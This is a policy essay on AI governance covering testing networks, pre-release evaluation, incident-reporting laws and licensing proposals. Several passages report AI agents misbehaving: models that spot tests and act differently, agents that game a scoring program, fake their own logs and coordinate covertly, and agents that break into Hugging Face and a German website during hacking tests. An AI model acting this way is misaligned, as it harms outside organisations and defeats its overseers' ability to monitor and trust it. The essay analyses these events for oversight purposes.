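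Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes in an international network. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with UK AISI as its coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done, and describes the members' joint work on methods fairly well. Some members cooperate more closely in pairs. UK AISI agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety the following month.

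The network's joint exercises show how far its members are from a common test. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to make up facts about a text it had been given. A second exercise tested two freely downloadable models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts were designed to get the models to help with crimes, for example, or reveal private information. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, so a good result in English is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another language. AI graders also did not always agree with the human reviewers.

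The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered hacking. The institutes focused more on questions of method, such as how the number of attempts affects a score, than on how the models performed. The exercises pose little risk to the institutes' relations with developers, since none of them decides whether a company may release a model. They aim to harmonise testing methods, which governments will need if they ever want to use tests to restrain developers.

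### Access by consent

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given the institutes access to their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to settle on common rules. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute, and the two institutes later jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

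Testing before release has since become fairly routine at some companies, but it still depends on their consent. For example, UK AISI tested unreleased versions of two Claude models for a tendency to sabotage safety research, under what it calls "an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". If an institute published a harsh verdict, other developers might be less willing to let it test their models. The European Commission's legal power to evaluate models, in force since August 2026, is a rare exception to this reliance on consent.

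Models with public weights are another exception, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to run the tests, but they came too late to affect the models' release.

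The terms of access limit what testers can find out. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that outside testers need expertise and sufficient time, resources and access to the model. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, it had ten business days of access and received no payment. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

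Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside the companies. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. According to Akinai's Japanese-language *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff this kind of access, with company hardware and desks, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

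Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted METR. The last objection is the most serious for enforcement. Banks, by contrast, cannot dismiss their supervisors. METR could still damage Anthropic's reputation by announcing that it had lost access. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord are in a similar position, whereas Illinois law will require annual independent audits from 2028.

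### How hard the testers try

A test result depends partly on how much effort the testers put in. According to the UK government, UK AISI's testers needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safeguards, in an earlier generation of models, but several hours in a later one. Every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. A tester who stopped after an hour might have reported that the later models were secure.

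Testing for dangerous capabilities raises the same difficulty, because it is far easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though METR had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic for this judgment. Harder tests take time to build, and each generation of models makes some of the old ones too easy to be useful.

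Testers can also easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 runs, a tester who watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of not seeing it. After release, the same model may run millions of times.

A regulator that wanted comparable results would therefore have to set a minimum effort, including working hours, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a minimum period for testing before release. This would delay a developer while its rivals continued to release models, so it would have to apply to all developers.

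### Models that recognise tests

Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a model might recognise an evaluation and behave well only during it. They compared training a model to pass an outside audit with Volkswagen's use of software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a laboratory test. An AI developer could produce such a model without intending to cheat, because if it keeps rejecting models that fail the tests, it may end up selecting ones that are good at spotting them.

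Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests differed, so the two figures do not measure a trend. They may also be too low, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put such suspicions into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes.

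Evaluation results are misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test and suspects one less often in real use. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will see misbehaviour in about 0.18% of runs (0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2%). If it never suspected a test in real use, the rate there would be 2%, about eleven times as high. If it were equally suspicious in both settings, the two rates would match. Testers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in real use, and only the developer is likely to have enough records to show this.

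Models can also behave worse when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing as a hazard in 2023, citing GPT-4's deception of a worker on an odd-jobs website.

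Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the exercise for UK AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

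Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this may become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

### What reviewers see and the public does not

Outside scrutiny has led to findings that companies missed on their own. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, and that staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. METR (2026) also found that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately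 support its conclusion about the risk of automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

However, the public often has to take the reviewer's word. In its August report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

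The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this judgement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it and did neither, which counts in its favour. But if a company vetoed a review, outsiders might never know the review existed.

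METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate for the company and perhaps for everyone else, but removing the evidence means that another government could not repeat the analysis.

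Reviewers and companies may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already passed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold and had the final say. Five days later, the company said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

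Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. A company would also find it harder to choose a friendly evaluator without being noticed, because anyone could see how little the evaluator had examined.

### Relying on another country's test

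A government that receives a test result from abroad has to know which version of the model the testers used, because developers update their models often and a product may have different filters or run in a different language in the receiving country. The government also has to know how hard the testers tried, and it has to trust them, which may be difficult when the testing body also promotes its country's industry. Foreign governments may wonder whether CAISI would be as tough on an American model as its predecessor was on DeepSeek's.

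Countries have solved a similar problem for chemicals. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and rules of good practice. Governments inspect the laboratories and review one another's inspection programmes. Each country decides whether to allow the chemical, so countries need to agree on test methods but not on safety limits. This is a realistic model for AI, but governments would first have to agree on test guidelines and find a way to inspect the testers.

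National security makes it harder for governments to recognise each other's test results. A good test of whether a model can help build a nuclear or biological weapon contains information that would help to build one. Testers also have to keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train models to pass. The UK government says UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. In the United States, Anthropic has worked with the nuclear weapons agency on tests whose details are classified. A foreign government may therefore learn only that a model has passed, without seeing the questions or answers.

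Close allies may accept one another's secret tests, since they already share intelligence. China and the United States would be very unlikely to accept each other's. Even allies may limit what they accept. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, about thirty countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products, but generally only at the less demanding levels of testing, and members can make exceptions for national security.

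A government that doubts a foreign test result could ask the developer for access and run its own tests. A country with a large market has a good chance of getting access, much better than a country with a small one. The staff exchanges planned at Bletchley might help smaller countries, because a visiting expert could watch a secret test without taking the questions home. The host government would have to be willing to give the visitor a security clearance.

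## Information sharing and incident reporting

A country without its own testers depends on what developers and other governments tell it. Developers can report to a government before releasing a model or after something goes wrong. They can also warn one another, and governments can share what they know. The most detailed proposals of 2023 covered reporting before release. American laws on reporting accidents followed about two years later.

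### Reports before release

In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. The same week, Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that access might not give officials enough warning. They pointed out that officials could learn some things before a model was finished, and that developers ran tests the government did not yet have the skills to repeat.

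They wanted developers of the largest or most general models to send the government a "training run report". Officials would ideally receive a version at least a month before training began and a fuller one at least a month before release, with updates during training and afterwards. The report would list every test the developer had run for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapon design, along with the results. It would also state how much computing power the developer used, on which chips, and where. A team of three in the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence would study the reports and advise standards bodies, regulators and national security planners.

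The scheme was voluntary and had no penalties. Mulani and Whittlestone worried that developers might stop looking for risks if officials could use the results against them, so they suggested that the government give assurances about how it would use the information, possibly including protection from liability. These would make companies more candid, but they would also limit what the government could do about a bad result. Britain did not adopt the scheme in this form, but its testing institute became the main recipient of such information, which companies still shared voluntarily.

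President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made similar reports compulsory in the United States. The requirement covered companies training, or intending to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to keep the federal government informed about their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-teaming. Companies that owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

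The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Critics thought this stretched the law too far. The Act's penalty for wilfully withholding such information is also weak, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The order gave officials no power to block a model if they disliked the results. In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump did not need Congress to revoke it because Biden had issued it as an executive order.

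### What companies tell one another

An attack that gets round one model's safeguards may well work on a rival's. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange warnings about such attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began in July 2023. The members did not sign an agreement on sharing until March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

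The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what members may share. They can report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities, including hacking, help with weapons and the ability to act autonomously. A company that receives a warning may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve its safeguards or design a better test. Sharing is continuous and has no deadlines.

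The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* explains that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and hacking. The Forum reports that this has made members' models safer, but the update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. A member could also use its rivals' warnings while withholding its own discoveries, and the others would have trouble noticing.

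All six members of the Forum are American. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers and to explore channels to governments. Until it shares with other developers, a French or Chinese developer may not hear of a weakness that its American rivals have already fixed.

### The state laws on incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out what a large developer has to publish or report:

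| Document | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year, with important changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
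| Report of a "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury. The second is loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

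This definition leaves out some alarming events. For example, if foreign spies stole a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would usually not require the developer to report the theft.

An incident report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The Office of Emergency Services has to review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the office will also publish a yearly summary without names. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

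New York and Illinois have copied much of California's rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, though its audit requirement starts a year later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, so the other two share any gap in California's definition.

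### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

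METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. They divided up the work of fooling the program that scored the test, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scoring worked.

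Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without naming OpenAI. According to KQED, Hugging Face described more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company itself discovered the activity several days later. A security alert on 19 July led staff to what the agents were doing. The next day, staff found signs that this activity was linked to the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed the link on 21 July.

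OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents had started leaving messages for one another during training in May, and around 26 May an OpenAI team noticed both this and unauthorised internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to another message board, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the package store after finding that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. It resumed the hacking tests two days later. The company accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

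Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic found four cases in its records of hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

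### Whether OpenAI had to report it

A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the office had decided the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. If the event had qualified, and if OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company would have had until 4 August to report it. If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI made its public statement before both dates.

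Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that provision in July and found each part uncertain. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. But the public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The last requirement, that the event show a materially higher catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet.

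METR's report, published on 26 August, supplied some of the missing evidence. The agents had done extensive research on how to fake, edit or delete their own records because they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had faked some entries, though only on a small scale. This strengthens the case that the agents deceived their developer, but it was published more than two weeks after the state announced its view. Arnold and Llerena mainly object to the definition because a developer may need a full investigation to know whether an event qualifies, when the purpose of reporting is to alert the government that an investigation is needed.

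SB 53 also required OpenAI to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it used internally, whether or not anything had happened that met the law's definition of an incident. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so the public cannot use such requests to find out whether any of them mentioned the events of May. Biden's order might have given the government more information if it had survived. It applied during training, so it could have covered a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, provided the model passed the computing threshold. The order did not separately require companies to report accidents, though officials could have asked about the results of hacking tests.

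The Frontier Model Forum's agreement allowed OpenAI to warn the other five members but set no deadline. Hugging Face is not a member.

Most of what the public knows therefore comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to admit. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI confined the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the report. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents and the quality of OpenAI's response, so METR could not answer what Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI called, in Mission Local, the "open question of what OpenAI knew and when".

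METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. It wrote that this risk influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about losing future invitations.

### What an affected foreign government was owed

In the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board. Seetharaman and Satter made this public on 4 September in a Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, which drew on new research and two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company confirmed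 the incident only after the Reuters story appeared. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, then counted 18 more sites that the agents had used between May and July.

American state law did not entitle Germany to incident reports. SB 53 lists the bodies to which California may pass a report, and no foreign government is among them. The promise that governments made at Bletchley in 2023 did not entitle Germany to reports either, because it covered only the results of safety tests, set no deadline and did not mention accidents.

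Germany was covered by the European Union's own incident duties for developers that sell there. On 7 September a European Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had sent the Commission a report on the incident and that the two were in close contact (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). A country outside the EU without such a law, like Kenya, would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill or on journalists for information.

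Information may soon flow more easily from Europe to the United States than the other way. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. They want the United States to exchange selected reports with close allies, since collecting the information costs more than sharing it. They are also puzzled that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal models, which could keep a national security warning from going beyond a state agency in Illinois. Rivals have fewer existing arrangements to build on, though in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents.

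### Why companies and governments hold back

Trade secrets are the most common reason to withhold information. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. California must also weigh similar risks before it shares an incident report with another authority.

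Competition law restricts what rivals may discuss, because companies that meet to talk about future products could end up agreeing to limit competition. This helps explain the Forum's year of legal work and its short list of permitted subjects. Sharing jailbreaks is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement by the same six companies to delay their next models would be much harder, even if safety were the reason.

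Governments may also be unable to show classified information to foreign officials or even to a company's own staff. Every additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. Safety information can itself be dangerous. A detailed account of how agents escaped from a test environment would help other developers fix the weakness, but it would also help attackers look for similar ones.

The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. It argues that companies will share less if a conversation between them can trigger a legal duty to report, and it mentions aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have faced similar problems. It also wants a precise definition of an incident and enough time for analysis, because vague rules could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. The Forum's members have an interest in limiting these reports because they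 would have to write them, but too many false alarms would be a real problem for a small state office.

Arnold and Llerena want broader definitions, under which developers would report unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and safety failures, including some that harm nobody. Events in the summer of 2026 support their position. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins did not trigger SB 53 either. A one-page report also takes a large company almost no effort. The two sides could probably agree on timing. A developer could send a brief notice at once and a full account after containing the problem, and SB 53 already allows amended reports.

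*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Even OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It has a commercial reason, because a company that voluntarily discloses an accident attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's Attorney General opened an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A rival that followed these events might well disclose less unless the law required it to disclose.

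### Finding out what a company did not report

A regulator can check a report it has received more easily than it can notice that one is missing. Outsiders can detect some breaches from public documents. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked. According to Fortune (2026), the company also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The watchdog could make its accusation because the framework and the report on the model were both public, but it had no comparable way to find any accident that OpenAI had not disclosed.

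The possible fine does little to make up for this. Suppose a developer thinks California has a one in ten chance of learning of an unreported incident, and that the Attorney General will then certainly win the maximum penalty. The expected fine is 0.1 × $1 million = $100,000, which is less than 0.02% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be subject to it. Avoiding a week of bad headlines could easily be worth more. The duty also begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot escape a duty to report by doing the assessments badly.

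METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of misbehaviour by their agents and to have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers (The Decoder). An auditor could compare such a log with the reports a government had received to find incidents the company had not reported. Without a log, the government may have to rely on an employee to disclose them.

### Whistleblowers

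SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting concerns or use contracts to stop them. The employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and generally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

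Courts can enforce the protection to some extent. If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees and can issue a temporary order while the case continues.

Whistleblower protection is much less certain for an accident like the one at OpenAI. If the event did not meet the threshold for an incident report, the company broke no reporting duty by staying silent. An employee who saw the agents' message board in May and told the Attorney General would then have needed to show reasonable cause to fear a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Many people would hesitate to risk their job on that judgment. Engineers outside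 the safety and security teams rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected violations.

The new provisions also do not cover disclosures to journalists or foreign regulators. Yet people speaking to reporters helped reveal the German incident, and a German official might have been the person who most needed to know about it.

### Developers in other countries

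California has an advantage in enforcement over most governments because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. It can sue them, question their staff and collect fines. Its position is weaker against developers based elsewhere. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing it uses and has no clause about territory, so its text could cover a company in Hangzhou or Paris. But California's courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state, and the Attorney General would have to show that the company did enough business in California. Foreign courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines.

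A foreign developer is therefore most likely to obey duties linked to something it wants in California, such as customers or an office. A developer that only puts its weights online for anyone to download has little to lose there. Outsiders could at least see its safety framework, or that it had none, but they could not see an accident inside its data centre. Californian law would not protect its employees if they lived and worked in China.

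Biden's order told the Department of Commerce to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who rented their computers to train large models that could be used for malicious hacking. The department published a proposal in January 2024. American officials could have fined cloud companies that failed to report, even where they could not fine the foreign developer. But the rule would have revealed nothing about models trained on a developer's own chips abroad.

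## Registration, licensing and liability

An official who reads a worrying incident report may have no power to hold back the model or make its developer pay for the damage. Several 2023 proposals would have created such powers through registration, licensing or liability. These differ in how much a developer must do before anything goes wrong. Licensing requires the most, because the developer needs an authority's approval before it can carry out an activity, and the authority can later withdraw that approval. Registration only requires the developer to officially record a model, a data centre or itself. Liability requires nothing in advance, but the developer has to pay if its model causes harm.

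Licensing and liability also place the burden of proof on different parties. A developer applying for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas in a liability case the victim or the government has to show that the developer is responsible for harm. This difference matters for frontier AI because tests often leave the evidence unclear, in which case a developer seeking a licence has to wait, but one facing a liability claim pays nothing.

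### A national registry

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed registries of large AI models in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published in July by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They wrote that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose, and so could not tell which further rules they needed.

Each country would register generative models (those that produce text, images or other content) above a threshold based on size and capabilities, set slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the model or the data. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first. The three thought existing laws, such as those on export controls, might allow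 the registry to start without new legislation.

The most useful idea for enforcement is a ban on deploying or using unregistered models. A bank buying an AI service, for example, would ask the seller for proof of registration, so customers would help enforce the ban. A developer that gave false or inadequate information would face penalties and, at a minimum, lose its registration, after which nobody could lawfully use the model. Losing registration would therefore have much the same effect as losing a licence, although a developer would not need anyone's approval to register.

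Customers can't help enforce registration when a company uses a model only for its own research. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most of those who complied would mean no harm, and thought the police could treat a failure to register as a reason for closer scrutiny. But the police would first have to learn that the unregistered model existed.

Officials would also have to check the entries and punish false ones. In a sample of American clinical trials, almost 55% broke the rules on recording results in a federal database. Officials could in theory fine sponsors thousands of dollars a day for delays, but they avoided doing so. A registry of AI models could easily have the same problem.

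### Licences in the Senate and in research

Senators responded well to Sam Altman's call for a licensing agency in May 2023. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* describes the call as the centrepiece of his testimony and quotes the committee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who said afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

Within months, senators made two further proposals. Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission to license dominant technology platforms, while Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to register and license advanced or high-risk models. Congress enacted neither. The Warren–Graham bill would have selected companies by their sales and monthly users, so it would not have covered OpenAI in the weeks before ChatGPT's release.

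Anderljung and colleagues considered licences alongside milder ways of making developers comply. The mildest was for companies to certify that they met voluntary standards, which the group thought would probably not be enough for frontier models. A government could also give a supervisory authority the power to demand information, inspect sites, name offenders publicly and fine them. In extreme cases the authority could shut a company out of the market, for example if the company ignored its instructions and kept releasing models that helped criminals do billions of dollars of damage.

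A supervisor of this kind acts only after a breach, whereas a licence takes effect before one. The group compared a licence to deploy a model with the approval of a new medicine, which a company may sell only after proper testing. They also considered a licence to develop a model, because thieves can steal it before release, staff and contractors already use it by then, and the developer may never intend to release it. Similar controls on research already exist. American aircraft makers need a special certificate to test an experimental plane, and laboratories must register to keep certain dangerous germs and toxins.

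The group thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that they could be too burdensome for the models of 2023.

### One model and three licences

Trager and colleagues turned the idea into a scheme with three licences. One covers models trained with compute above a threshold, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Another covers companies that train models with more than a certain amount of compute, and the last covers data centres with more than a set number of advanced chips, such as 1,000.

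A company that wanted to train a language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would need a licence for the model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

To get the first licence, which is for the company itself, the company has to show that its systems are secure, that it follows official guidance on sharing models, and that it has kept the rules in the past. It then applies for the model's licence before training starts, telling the regulator how it will train the model, on what data and on which computers. The company or an outside tester also assesses the risks the model could pose.

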